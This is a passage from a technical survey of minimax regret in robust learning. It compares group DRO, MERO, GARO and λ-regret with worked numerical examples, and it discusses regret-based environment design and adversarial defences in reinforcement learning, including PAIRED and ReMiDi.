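MERO reduced maximum regret faster than Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm when both were used to train linear classifiers on two datasets. The first was synthetic, with six distributions in which 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 percent of the labels were wrong. The second was Adult, a set of 48,842 personal records used to predict income, divided into six groups by race and gender. On the synthetic data, MERO took 255 seconds to bring the maximum regret down to 0.05, compared with 1,471 seconds for the older algorithm. On Adult, it took 20 seconds to reach 0.03, compared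 with 142.

As expected, group DRO had lower risk than MERO on the two noisiest synthetic distributions and higher risk on the other four. On the Adult dataset, group DRO was slightly better on the three groups with high risk. It was also faster, because it needs no specialists.

Training a specialist for each distribution takes a lot of computation when there are many distributions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a single reference model could then replace all the specialists, and researchers who train language models have used similar schemes. However, comparing the shared model with a reference model no longer measures regret. If the reference model does badly on one distribution, a shared model that also does badly there will appear to have low regret.

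### Groups with different sizes and noise levels

Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, use a fixed dataset whose examples come from known groups. Before the main training, they fit the best model for each group and use its average loss as that group's benchmark. At each training step, they calculate every group's regret and solve a small optimisation problem to set each group's weight in the update. For smooth, strongly convex losses, the distance from the optimum shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at every step.

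A small regression example with invented figures shows how their method differs from three others. Suppose the outcome is a slope times one input plus noise, and the input has mean 0 and variance 1. Group 1 makes up 90 percent of the data and has a slope of 1 and a noise variance of 1. Group 2 makes up the rest and has a slope of 3 and a noise variance of 6. A model's regret in a group is the squared difference between its slope and the group's.

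| Method | Chosen slope | Regret in group 1 | Regret in group 2 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on all the data | 1.2 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| Group DRO | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Maximin explained variance | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Minimax regret | 2 | 1 | 1 | **1** |

ERM's slope is closer to the larger group's. Group DRO fits only group 2, the noisy group, because that group has the higher risk even at its own best slope. The third method measures improvement over a model that always predicts zero, and this shared baseline pulls its slope towards zero. Minimax regret gives the midpoint of the two groups' slopes, whatever the noise levels and group sizes. With several inputs whose variances and correlations are the same in every group, the minimax regret solution is the centre of the smallest ellipsoid that encloses all the groups' coefficients.

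This independence from noise and group size holds exactly only with unlimited data. A model fitted to a few examples also fits some of their noise, which makes the benchmark loss too low and the group's estimated regret too high. In least-squares regression with $k$ coefficients and $n$ examples, the expected overestimate is the noise variance times $k/n$. With 10 coefficients, 100 examples and a noise variance of 6, this is 0.6. SMRO reduces the influence of poorly estimated regrets, and a weighted form of MERO by Zhang and colleagues is meant to do the same.

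Mo and colleagues also consider groups that are absent from the training data. If the observed groups are a random sample from a larger population of groups, the guarantee extends to the whole population with an extra error that shrinks as the sample grows. This error shrinks more slowly if groups close to the worst case are rare, because the sample may contain none of them.

Their main test on real data used 41,799 patients at 100 American centres whose kidney transplants had eventually failed. The task was to predict the time to failure from details of the patient and donor. The researchers held back 100 patients per centre for testing and repeated the experiment 30 times. On the original data, all four methods had similar maximum regrets, with ERM's slightly lower than the rest. Clear differences appeared only after the researchers altered the outcomes at one centre. Adding random noise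 there raised the maximum regret of group DRO fastest, while changing how the inputs affected the outcome harmed ERM and maximin explained variance most. Minimax regret matched or beat the other three throughout. The experiment therefore supports the theory about noise and differing effects, but gives no evidence that minimax regret was needed for the unaltered transplant data.

### A test with neural networks

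The guarantees for MERO and for Mo and colleagues' algorithm assume convex losses, which neural networks do not have. Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, tested MRO on a ResNet-50 network that classifies hair as blond or dark in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They divided the photographs into four groups (blond women, blond men, dark-haired women and dark-haired men) and trained a separate network on each to obtain the benchmarks.

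They ran the test with the original labels, then again after replacing half the labels in the two dark-haired groups with random ones chosen by coin flip. The table shows the largest shortfall in accuracy among the four groups, in percentage points, and the training time with the original labels.

| Method | Original labels | Noisy labels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | **10.00** | 28.89 | 4 h 49 min |
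| MRO | **10.00** | **10.00** | 12 h 30 min |
| Adversarial moments | 13.33 | **10.00** | 7 h 28 min |

The tie on the original labels is expected because everyone in a group has the same hair colour, so always giving the same answer makes no errors within that group and regret equals the error rate. The coin flips give the dark-haired groups errors that no network can avoid. Group DRO concentrated on those groups and misclassified many blond men, while MRO did not. Part of the gap may come from when training stopped. Hastings and colleagues stopped every method at its highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, which was after two passes through the data for group DRO and eight for MRO.

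About 60 percent of MRO's training time went on the four benchmark networks. The third method, which Hastings and colleagues propose, avoids them by training one adversary network $g$ alongside the main network $h$. For each group, the adversary tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[2\,(Y-h(X))\,g(X)-g(X)^2\big],$$

where $X$ is the input and $Y$ the outcome. It does best by predicting the average error of $h$ for each kind of input. Random noise averages out to zero, so it gives the adversary nothing to predict. Hastings and colleagues prove that, with squared loss and a suitable class of adversaries, the maximum of this expression equals the regret of $h$. The adversary receives the group as an additional input, so a single network can serve all the groups. On CelebA this cut the training time by 40 percent compared with MRO, but average accuracy was lower on both versions of the data, at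 89.3 against 92.5 percent with the original labels and 71.3 against 73.9 percent with the noisy ones.

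## Can minimising regret leave a model less protected?

Savage proposed minimax regret because he found the worst-case rule too pessimistic, but Kurtz and van Parys argue that minimax regret can be too optimistic. An avoidable loss adds as much to regret in an easy case as an equal one does in a hard case. Minimising the maximum regret may therefore increase the loss in the hard case to reduce it in the easy one. The resulting decision can have a higher worst-case loss than one made without considering uncertainty at all.

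### The location example

Kurtz and van Parys consider a planner who must choose a site for a hub with only a forecast of where its customers will be. The cost is the average squared distance between the hub and the customers. As in the forecasting problem, this equals the squared distance from the hub to the customers' true mean $m$, plus a variance that no choice can reduce. The regret of a hub at $\mu$ is therefore $\|\mu-m\|^2$. The attack budget γ limits how far customers may be from their forecast positions on average.

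Suppose first that customers could be anywhere. With a budget of γ, the mean can then move by up to γ in any direction, so the possible means fill a disc centred on the forecast mean. The centre has the smallest maximum regret, so the regret-optimal hub is the one that a planner with no concern for robustness would build, however large the budget.

The worst-case rule does no better here. An adversary can move a fraction γ/D of the customers by a distance D, which uses the whole budget and raises the cost by roughly γD. Since D has no limit, every site has an infinite worst-case cost. If the budget limits the root-mean-square distance instead, the worst-case cost is finite:

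$$\Big(\sqrt{v_0+\|\mu-m_0\|^2}+\gamma\Big)^2,$$

where $m_0$ and $v_0$ are the forecast mean and variance. This is also lowest at $m_0$, so both criteria choose the forecast hub. The lack of extra protection in the unbounded case is thus no special fault of regret.

The objection is stronger when customers can live only in a bounded area. In Kurtz and van Parys's bounded example, the regret-optimal hub has a higher worst-case cost than the forecast hub at every budget, including zero. If the budget is large enough to allow any distribution over the area, the regret-optimal and worst-case hubs are both at the area's centre, so the two rules can disagree only at smaller budgets.

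An example with invented figures, set on a straight road, shows how a hub can be worse at every budget. The forecast distribution of customers has a mean at kilometre 5 and a variance of 4. In the easy case, all customers live at kilometre 0. In the hard case, they are scattered around kilometre 6 with a variance of 40. A budget of zero allows only the forecast, and the full budget allows all three distributions.

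| Hub | Cost under forecast | Cost in easy case | Cost in hard case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilometre 5 (forecast mean) | **4** | 25 | 41 | 25 |
| Kilometre 6 (worst-case rule) | 5 | 36 | **40** | 36 |
| Kilometre 3 (minimax regret) | 8 | **9** | 49 | **9** |

Minimax regret selects the point halfway between 0 and 6. Compared with the forecast hub, this site costs 4 more if the forecast is right and 8 more in the hard case. It costs less only in the easy case, by 16.

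### Is the optimism a mistake?

If the costs are sums of money and nobody knows which case is more likely, a possible saving of 16 may justify a possible loss of 8. If a cost above 45 would bankrupt the company, the saving does not justify the loss. The objection therefore depends on whether a given difference in cost matters equally at every level of cost.

Fiechtner and Blanchet reply to Kurtz and van Parys that the response to uncertainty should depend on how much there is to gain and lose. In their newsvendor example, the order that minimises regret has a slightly lower worst-case profit than the ERM order but about half the regret. If papers are expensive enough, minimising regret can instead make the order more cautious. They accept that the rule can be bolder than ERM, but do not consider this a fault when the possible gains are large.

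Fiechtner and Blanchet also find that minimising regret often changes ERM's decision very little. For strictly convex quadratic losses, with no limits on the decision or the data, ERM minimises maximum regret at every budget, provided the budget limits the root-mean-square distance or a stricter measure. For other smooth losses with a single ERM solution, the distance between the regret-optimal decision and ERM's shrinks faster than the budget, whereas the DRO decision typically moves away from ERM's in proportion to the budget. They conclude that ERM is good enough in such cases. Someone who wants worst-case protection could conclude that minimising regret adds almost no protection at small budgets.

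The quadratic result does not extend to linear regression, where the model's coefficients multiply the uncertain inputs. Suppose the training inputs have a standard deviation of 0.001 and every outcome is exactly 100 times its input. ERM learns a coefficient of 100. If the inputs after deployment have a standard deviation of 0.1 and every outcome is 0, the average squared error is 100² × 0.1² = 100, although a coefficient of 0 would give an error of 0. Dividing the training inputs by 10, but not the outcomes, would raise ERM's error to 10,000 and barely change the size of the perturbation. Nietert and Kuhn prove that ERM's maximum regret has no upper limit in problems of this kind. For MRO, they prove a limit proportional to $\kappa\varepsilon^2$, where κ measures the problem's sensitivity to small perturbations, so minimising regret can give substantial protection that ERM lacks.

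The loss of worst-case protection also has a limit. The benchmark is never below $W(h_W)$, the highest worst-case accuracy of any model, so the lower bound on maximum regret derived earlier gives

$$W(h_W)-W(h)\le \mathrm{MR}(h).$$

Kurtz and van Parys state the equivalent inequality for costs. A model whose maximum regret is 2 percentage points has a worst-case accuracy at most 2 points below the best possible, so the optimism can do serious harm only if every model has a large maximum regret. In the road example, the hub at kilometre 3 reaches this limit, since its maximum regret is 9 and its worst-case cost is 9 above the lowest possible.

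### Adversarial regret at every budget

Kurtz and van Parys propose a criterion that gives no credit for savings in easy cases. Let $V(x,\gamma)$ be the highest cost of decision $x$ under any perturbation within budget γ. Their adversarial regret is

$$A(x,\gamma)=V(x,\gamma)-\min_{x'}V(x',\gamma),$$

the gap between the decision's worst-case cost and the lowest worst-case cost possible at the same budget. As noted earlier, it can rank decisions differently from worst-case cost only when the right budget is unknown. A neural network's predictions, for example, may usually be accurate even though the only provable limit on their error is enormous.

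Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization (GARO) controls the gap at all budgets at once:

$$\min_{x,\;\alpha\ge 0}\alpha\quad\text{subject to}\quad A(x,\gamma)\le\alpha\,\varphi(\gamma)\ \text{ for every budget }\gamma.$$

The function φ sets how much the gap may grow with the budget. In the absolute form, φ is always 1, so α is the largest gap. In the relative form, φ(γ) is the lowest possible worst-case cost at γ, so α is the largest gap as a fraction of that cost.

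The absolute form is a minimax regret rule with the budget as the unknown instead of the perturbation. On the road, it selects kilometre 5.5, where the worst-case cost is 0.25 above the lowest possible at both budgets. The easy case does not affect this choice, because it is never the worst case for any hub between kilometres 5 and 6. In the paper's bounded example, GARO keeps the gap below about 0.046 at every budget. The forecast hub has no gap at a budget of zero, so Kurtz and van Parys cannot be right that GARO's hub has a smaller gap than the others across the whole range. They do prove that no other decision has a smaller gap than GARO's at every budget, a property their regret-optimal hub lacks.

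The absolute and relative forms of regret can rank classifiers very differently. The earlier comparison of CIFAR-10 networks in effect used the absolute form with two budgets, measuring regret without an attack and under AutoAttack, and it selected KL-PGD. The table applies the relative form to the same error rates.

| Network | Error without attack | Excess over lowest | Error under AutoAttack | Excess over lowest |
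|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 5.15% | 0% | 100% | 96% |
| KL-PGD | 12.45% | 142% | 55.23% | 8% |
| TRADES | 16.66% | 223% | 51.01% | 0.1% |
| CLP | 18.53% | 260% | 50.95% | 0% |

ERM has the smallest maximum excess of the four, so the relative form selects a network that misclassifies every image under attack. This happens because the lowest error without an attack is so small that even a modest increase is large relative to it. The lowest error under attack is above 50%, so misclassifying every image less than doubles it.

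### Computing GARO

Exact minimax regret is NP-hard even for problems with linear costs and constraints. GARO is easier to compute because its benchmarks are solutions to ordinary worst-case problems. The simplest method checks a grid of budgets, and the error in α shrinks in proportion to the spacing of the grid. Kurtz and van Parys also give an algorithm that picks the budgets as it goes:

1. Find the decision with the smallest α for the budgets on a list, which is empty at first.
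2. Search all budgets for the one at which this decision exceeds its permitted gap by the most.
3. Add that budget to the list and repeat, until the largest excess is below a chosen tolerance.

The absolute and relative forms require checking only the smallest and largest budgets if each decision's worst-case cost rises linearly with γ, as it does for linear costs with a simple limit on the error.

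The relative form also has a guarantee for some estimation problems. Suppose an estimate's margin of error depends on what share of the data is corrupted, and nobody knows that share. GARO then reproduces a method that the statistician Oleg Lepskii published in 1993, whose error is, with high probability, at most about twice the margin available to someone who knew the share. In general, however, α may be large, and then no decision stays close to the best one at every budget.

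### Tests on simulated purchasing problems

Kurtz and van Parys tested GARO on a problem with 50 items, in which a buyer must meet a total requirement as cheaply as possible without knowing the items' costs. For each of three ways of simulating costs, they combined five versions of the problem with five datasets. Each dataset contained 5,000 lists of costs, 80 percent for choosing the quantities and 20 percent for testing them. GARO used a grid of 100 budgets and $\varphi(\gamma)=(1+\gamma)^q$, where a larger $q$ allows wider gaps at large budgets.

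With normally distributed costs, GARO gave a better balance of average and worst-case cost than the other methods when $q$ was 0.5 or more. In a second set, where items with a high average cost varied little, it had a lower average cost than the forecast-based decision when $q$ was 1 or more. In a third set, which contained rare, extremely high costs, GARO with $q$ of 1 or more had a higher worst-case cost than most of the alternatives, while $q=0$ was close to the best. GARO took about six seconds on the normally distributed costs, and the other methods took about a second or less.

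Minimax regret did very badly in the first set, but the test was hardly fair to it, so the results are better evidence for GARO than against minimax regret. Because exact regret was too hard to compute, the researchers considered only the training lists that fell within the budget, which they set at 10 to 50 percent of the budget needed to contain 99 percent of the lists. With 50 normally distributed costs, a budget of 20 percent would typically contain none of the 4,000 training lists, and one of 30 percent would contain only one or two. At 10 and 20 percent, the method returned the forecast-based decision. From 30 percent upwards its costs were very high, but at the lower end of that range its decisions were based on only a handful of lists.

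### When absolute failure matters

A regret of zero means only that no eligible model does better. Against the strongest JPEG attack described earlier, the best specialised network has zero regret when its own accuracy is the benchmark, yet it labelled only 1.1 percent of photographs correctly. If a misread traffic sign causes a crash, the crash is just as harmful when every other classifier would have misread the sign too.

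Some uses require proof that accuracy will never fall below a fixed floor. Maximum regret alone is not enough to prove this, because the floor it implies, $b_{\min}-\mathrm{MR}(h)$, also requires a proven lower bound on the benchmark's accuracy. Proving a lower bound on the model's own worst-case accuracy is more direct.

Developers can build a threshold into regret by calculating regret from harm instead of accuracy. Suppose harm is 1 if accuracy falls below 0.54 and 0 otherwise. Under the severe perturbation in the earlier example, only model C reaches 0.54, so A and B each have a regret of 1. C has a regret of 0 under all three conditions, and both criteria select it.

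If the threshold is 0.65 instead, all three models cause harm under the severe perturbation. Each then has a worst-case harm of 1, so the worst-case rule ranks them equally. Minimising regret still rules out C, which also falls below the threshold in the other two conditions. The main reply to the case for worst-case accuracy is that, as in the loan example, the guarantee helps little in choosing between models that all fail, though it may be a good reason to deploy none of them.

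A guarantee can also be too weak to use even when some decisions perform well. In the location problem, if the smallest circle around the area has a radius of 100 kilometres and customers may move by 1 kilometre on average, the lowest possible worst-case cost is at least 50 by Kurtz and van Parys's formula, while the forecast hub's regret is at most 1. In their purchasing experiment, the budgets that gave the worst-case rule its best results were too small to contain any of the training or test lists, so the formal guarantee covered none of the cases in which the decisions had performed well.

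### Combining the criteria

A developer can require a minimum worst-case accuracy and then choose the model with the smallest maximum regret among those that meet it. Among models A, B and C, the developer would choose B if the minimum is 0.52 or lower. If the minimum is 0.55, the choice would be C, whose maximum regret is 0.38, compared with 0.06 for B. None of the three meets a minimum above 0.55.

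The trade-off is milder at first for the four CIFAR-10 networks. KL-PGD meets any floor up to 44.77 percent. A floor of 48 percent requires TRADES, which adds about 4 points of maximum regret. A floor of 49.05 percent requires CLP, which adds about 2 more. A floor therefore prevents the optimism that Kurtz and van Parys describe, but small changes to the floor can have large effects.

A rule without a sharp threshold is λ-regret, which Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2024), in *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making*, use to study several criteria together. For accuracy, it is

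$$\max_u\big[\lambda\,b(u)-\mathrm{acc}(h,u)\big],$$

where $b(u)$ is the benchmark. Setting λ to 0 gives the worst-case rule, and setting it to 1 gives minimax regret. Among the three models, the rule selects C if λ is below about 0.19 and B if it is above. It gives no guaranteed floor, and the developer has to justify the choice of λ.

Anunrojwong and his co-authors study a seller who sets a price without knowing exactly how much buyers will pay. If the seller knows only the average and the maximum that buyers would pay, minimising maximum regret can reduce guaranteed revenue to 45 percent of the highest possible guarantee. That figure is for the regret-minimising pricing rule with the highest guaranteed revenue, so breaking ties differently would not improve it. Maximising guaranteed revenue, in turn, can raise maximum regret to about 1.7 times the smallest possible.

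The researchers then looked for a pricing rule that does well on guaranteed revenue, maximum regret and the lowest ratio of revenue to the benchmark. They scored rules on each criterion relative to the best achievable result. They set a target score, such as 80 percent, used a linear program to check whether any rule reaches it on all three criteria, and then raised or lowered the target. The table shows each rule's lowest score across the three criteria in the least favourable case they tested.

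| What the seller knows, besides the maximum | Combined rule | Highest guaranteed revenue | Minimax regret | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | **92%** | 58% | 44% | 68% |
| Average and variance | **86%** | 51% | 49% | 71% |
| Median | **61%** | 34% | 0% | 41% |
| Minimum | **58%** | 33% | 0% | 31% |

A seller who knows the average thus gives up at most 8 percent of the best guaranteed revenue and has a maximum regret at most about 9 percent above the smallest possible. A seller with less informative statistics gives up more to compromise. The combined rule may also choose prices at random, which makes compromise easier than for a developer who must deploy one fixed model. Even so, of the four CIFAR-10 networks, KL-PGD has the smallest maximum regret and 91 percent of the highest worst-case accuracy.

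Another approach, satisficing, sets a cost target and chooses the decision whose cost rises most slowly above it as the forecast error grows. Kurtz and van Parys prove that, if the problem is convex, at least one satisficing solution is also a worst-case solution for some budget, so setting a target is mainly another way to set the budget. Choosing from a short list of models is not a convex problem, and satisficing can then select an option that is not the worst-case choice for any budget. In one of their examples, three options have worst-case costs of 2γ, 1 + γ and about 0.5 + 1.77γ when the forecast error is at most γ. One of the first two always has a lower worst-case cost than the third, but satisficing with a target of 0.5 selects the third. The second option misses the target even when the forecast is right, and the first option's cost rises faster than the third's.

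*Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) proves that an algorithm for repeated games can keep its expected loss at most a constant above that of a chosen safe strategy, however many rounds it plays, while its cumulative regret against any other fixed strategy grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. The safe strategy must give every action some probability. Like other results on cumulative regret, this one does not apply to a model that stays fixed after deployment.

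## Does minimax regret work for agents trained by reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error in an environment such as a maze or a simulated road. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and its return is the total reward from one attempt, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. Researchers call each particular version of the environment a level. Policies now take the place of models, returns the place of accuracies and levels the place of perturbations. If $U(\pi,\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, then

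$$\mathrm{regret}(\pi,\theta)=\max_{\pi'}U(\pi',\theta)-U(\pi,\theta).$$

The choice of criterion also affects what the agent can learn, because the adversary chooses the levels on which the agent practises.

### Unsolvable levels

Suppose an adversary can put walls anywhere in a maze, and an agent that never reaches the goal gets a return of zero. An adversary that minimises return can wall off the goal. Every policy then has a worst-case return of zero, so they all tie under the worst-case rule. The agent learns nothing because no action earns a reward. Regret in the sealed maze is also zero, since no policy could do better. To maximise regret, the adversary has to find a maze that the agent fails and another policy could solve.

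*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which every minimax regret policy succeeds in every level where success is possible. Some policy must be able to do this, and returns must fall into two bands, success and failure, separated by a gap wider than either band. Failing a solvable level then causes regret at least as large as the gap, while a policy that succeeds wherever possible always has regret smaller than the gap.

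Neither worst-case return nor average return has this property. If one policy earns 0 in both of two levels and another earns 100 and −1, the worst-case rule selects the first, which never succeeds. Average return can favour policies that sometimes fail. If one policy earns 75 in all five levels, and five rivals each earn 0 in a different level and 100 in the other four, the rivals have the higher average, at 80. Minimax regret selects the reliable policy because its maximum regret is 25, compared with 100 for each rival.

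Developers can limit the adversary's strength to keep levels solvable, but they then have to choose the limit. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the effects of an attack compound from step to step, so strong attacks can make a task unsolvable while weak ones teach little robustness. Dennis and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot against an adversary that could push its joints, and raised the adversary's strength from 10 to 100 percent of the robot's own over the first 300 rounds of training. At full strength, the return-minimising adversary drove the robot's return to zero for the rest of training. Their regret-based method, PAIRED, kept the task feasible, and the robot it trained coped better with changes in mass and friction.

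### How PAIRED works

PAIRED trains three networks together. The protagonist is the agent that the developers want to use, the antagonist is a second agent that provides the benchmark, and the adversary builds the levels. Training repeats four steps:

1. The adversary builds a level. In the maze experiments, it places the agent, the goal and up to 50 walls on a grid of 13 by 13 squares.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the level several times.
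3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's highest return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this estimate, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

If faster solutions earn more reward, the antagonist gets its highest returns in easy levels. The adversary therefore does best with the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. Once the protagonist has mastered that level, the adversary has to build a harder one.

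Within a given level, the protagonist learns the same thing from regret as from its own return, because its actions do not affect the antagonist's return. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) proves the equivalent result for a driving planner compared with a fixed reference planner under the same attack. Using regret instead of return matters mainly because it changes which levels the adversary builds.

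The estimate in step 3 is less noisy than a comparison of single attempts, but luck can make it too high. Suppose every attempt has a 0.5 chance of success, whatever the policy. All policies then have the same average, so true regret is zero. But with four attempts each, the antagonist succeeds at least once with probability 15/16, and the expected estimate is about 0.44.

Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on mazes designed by people. PAIRED's agents solved a labyrinth in 40 percent of attempts and a complex maze in 18 percent. Agents trained against a return-minimising adversary solved them in 10 and 0 percent of attempts, and agents trained on random levels solved neither. Each figure covers only 50 attempts, ten by each of five trained agents. PAIRED's advantage over the other methods is still clear, although its agents failed most of the time.

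### What the equilibrium guarantee requires

PAIRED's protagonist is certain to follow a minimax regret policy if none of the three players can gain by changing its own behaviour alone (a Nash equilibrium) and the adversary and antagonist cannot gain by changing theirs together.

The second condition is essential. Suppose the adversary builds only sealed mazes, and neither the protagonist nor the antagonist has learned to walk. Neither agent can gain by learning, because no policy succeeds in a sealed maze. The adversary can't gain by opening the maze, because both agents would still fail. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the protagonist can't solve any maze. The adversary and the antagonist could escape it only if the adversary opened the maze at the same time as the antagonist learned to solve it.

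Without the second condition, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly. They also acknowledge that training several agents together may never reach an equilibrium.

Researchers have therefore looked for better benchmarks. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the antagonist in PAIRED can receive no learning signal, which makes PAIRED's regret estimate poor. It also discusses FARR, which trains a new policy for each level to obtain the benchmark. This takes a lot of computation, and the new policy may still fail in a hard level if an agent needs practice on easier ones first.

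*SPADE* (2026) estimates regret using hints instead of an antagonist. A language model designs tasks for a second agent and writes a hint of a few sentences for each one. Regret is high if the agent succeeds with the hint but fails without it, and low if it succeeds or fails both ways. Under idealised assumptions, the agent performs optimally without hints at every equilibrium in which neither side randomises. The estimate depends on the hint, since a solvable task looks impossible if its hint is useless.

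An imperfect benchmark can still be enough to test a finished agent, just as any rival tree gives a lower bound on a decision tree's maximum regret. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for football positions where reference policies outperform TiZero, a strong football-playing agent. It found one position where TiZero shot into its own goal. In about 70 percent of trials, the reference policy scored against TiZero within 128 steps; a full game lasts 3,000.

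### False observations

An adversary may leave the environment alone and change only what the agent observes, for example by shifting the apparent position of a nearby car. Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2023), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, define regret for this case as

$$\delta^{\pi,\mu}(z)=V^{\pi}(z)-V^{\pi,\mu}(z),$$

where $V^{\pi}(z)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ from observation $z$ without an attack, and $V^{\pi,\mu}(z)$ is its expected return under attacker $\mu$.

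Both terms describe the same policy, so this quantity measures how much an attack harms that policy without comparing it to a better one. A policy that ignores its observations can score perfectly, because false observations never change its actions. The severe perturbation lowers the accuracy of models A, B and C by 0.48, 0.40 and 0.05 respectively, so minimising the damage would select C, while minimax regret selects B.

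Belaire and colleagues do not minimise the damage directly, because there may be infinitely many attackers and standard learning algorithms do not apply. They use an approximation called cumulative contradictory expected regret (CCER):

$$\delta_{\mathrm{CCER}}(z_t)=R(z_t,a_t)-\min_{s\in N(z_t)}R(s,a_t)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_{\mathrm{CCER}}(z_{t+1})\big].$$

Here $a_t$ is the action that the policy takes after observing $z_t$, $R$ is the immediate reward, $N(z_t)$ contains the true states that an attacker could disguise as $z_t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose accelerating earns 1 if the gap to the next car is as large as it looks, but −5 if the gap is really shorter. Braking earns 0.6 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Accelerating adds 6 to CCER and braking adds 0.1, so an agent trained to minimize CCER learns to brake.

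CCER counts only differences in immediate reward and then assumes that the observation was true. A steering error that causes a crash five steps later may therefore add nothing to CCER. Minimizing CCER can also make an agent too cautious when nobody is attacking. One version of the defence, RAD-DRN, trains an extra network to choose between the action with the highest expected return and the one with the lowest CCER.

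The next table gives average scores on a simulated highway. CARRL and WocaR are worst-case methods, and RADIAL trains a network to keep its output stable under small changes. RAD-PPO adjusts its policy directly to lower CCER, and RAD-CHT prepares for a series of increasingly sophisticated attackers. The last column gives each method's maximum regret, measured against the best score in each of the first three columns.

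| Method | No attack | Trained attacker | Projected gradient descent | Lowest score | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARRL | 24.40 | 4.86 | 12.43 | 4.86 | 17.79 |
| WocaR | 21.49 | 6.15 | 6.19 | 6.15 | 16.50 |
| RADIAL | **28.55** | 2.42 | 14.97 | 2.42 | 20.23 |
| RAD-DRN | 24.85 | **22.65** | 18.80 | 18.80 | **3.70** |
| RAD-PPO | 21.01 | 20.59 | 20.02 | 20.02 | 7.54 |
| RAD-CHT | 21.83 | 21.10 | **21.48** | **21.10** | 6.72 |

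All three regret-based defences do far better under attack than the other methods. Among the three, RAD-CHT is best by worst-case score and RAD-DRN is best by minimax regret, but this ranking is uncertain because RAD-DRN's score under projected gradient descent varied so much. Belaire and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each method, so a method could look robust only because its attacker learned badly.

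A second test used an attack that strikes only at chosen moments. It changed RADIAL's action in 5 percent of attempts but cut its score to 4.16, from about 22 without an attack. It changed RAD-CHT's action in 60 percent of attempts, yet RAD-CHT scored 20.1. RAD-CHT evidently kept to situations where a wrong action did little harm.

The advantage is smaller in other environments. On a simulated walking robot, RAD-PPO scored 3,922 under one attack and WocaR scored 3,928. CCER gives little guidance in the video game Pong because most actions earn no immediate reward. Against a trained attacker in Pong, RAD-DRN scored 14.0, below WocaR's 18.7, but RAD-PPO scored 20.1.

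*On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) replaces this kind of regret with an error based on the agent's beliefs about the true state, so the agent no longer treats every possible disguise of that state alike. *Robust Critics* (2026) defends language models in long conversations by combining expected reward with a measure of how far results could fall if the other party had the worst plausible intent. Developers set how much weight each gets.

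### When regret cannot be lowered

Regret can mislead training if the benchmark uses information that the agent lacks. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a left and a right turn. The agent earns 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one, but cannot see which is correct. The best it can do is guess evenly, which earns 0 on average, while a policy made for that maze earns 1. The difference is a regret of 1 that no training can remove, which Beukman and colleagues call irreducible regret.

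Suppose the adversary can also build ordinary mazes, where success earns at most 0.9 and failure earns 0. An agent's regret on these mazes is at most 0.9, even if it never solves one. The adversary therefore keeps choosing T-mazes, where regret can reach 1, and the agent stops improving on ordinary mazes. An agent that solves every ordinary maze and one that solves none can both have a maximum regret of 1. The first dominates the second, but checking for dominance doesn't help if training never produces the better agent.

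Some recent methods choose levels by learnability instead. If an agent solves a level with probability $p$, the level's learnability score is $p(1-p)$, which is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses this score because computing exact regret requires the optimal policy for each level. The T-maze is still a problem, however, because an agent that guesses there succeeds half the time, so the maze gets the highest possible score.

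Beukman and colleagues instead refine minimax regret in stages:

1. Find a minimax regret policy and the levels that the adversary uses against it.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour for every sequence of observations and actions that can occur in those levels.
3. Remove those levels and minimise maximum regret over the rest, changing only the behaviour that is still free.
4. Repeat until no levels remain.

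In the example, the agent first learns to guess evenly in T-mazes, then learns to solve ordinary mazes in the next stage. Beukman and colleagues prove that each stage keeps the original limit on regret and never raises the maximum regret over the remaining levels. The agent may still fall short of the best possible performance on those levels, because the behaviour fixed in earlier stages can restrict what it does there.

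The ReMiDi algorithm worked well in tests designed to contain irreducible regret. In one test, the agent had to pull the correct lever out of 64, and the adversary could hide the answer, which made rewards and penalties ten times larger. Guessing with the answer hidden left a regret of about 19.7, while regret was at most 2 when the answer was visible. Ordinary regret-based training hardly ever showed the agent the answer, and the agent failed to use it when it was visible. ReMiDi's agent always pulled the correct lever when it could see the answer and guessed when it could not.

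On four simulated robots, ReMiDi scored between 193 and 344. Ordinary regret-based training scored between −50 and 126, and training on the lowest return scored between −49 and 148. The other two methods concentrated on levels where the robot had to guess an arbitrary action.

Beukman and colleagues note that irreducible regret had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy could do well in every level and partly because inaccurate regret estimates hid it. Using ReMiDi also requires knowing which sequences of observations and actions can occur in which levels. The researchers could calculate this exactly in their tests, but it may be impractical elsewhere.

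### Learning the wrong goal

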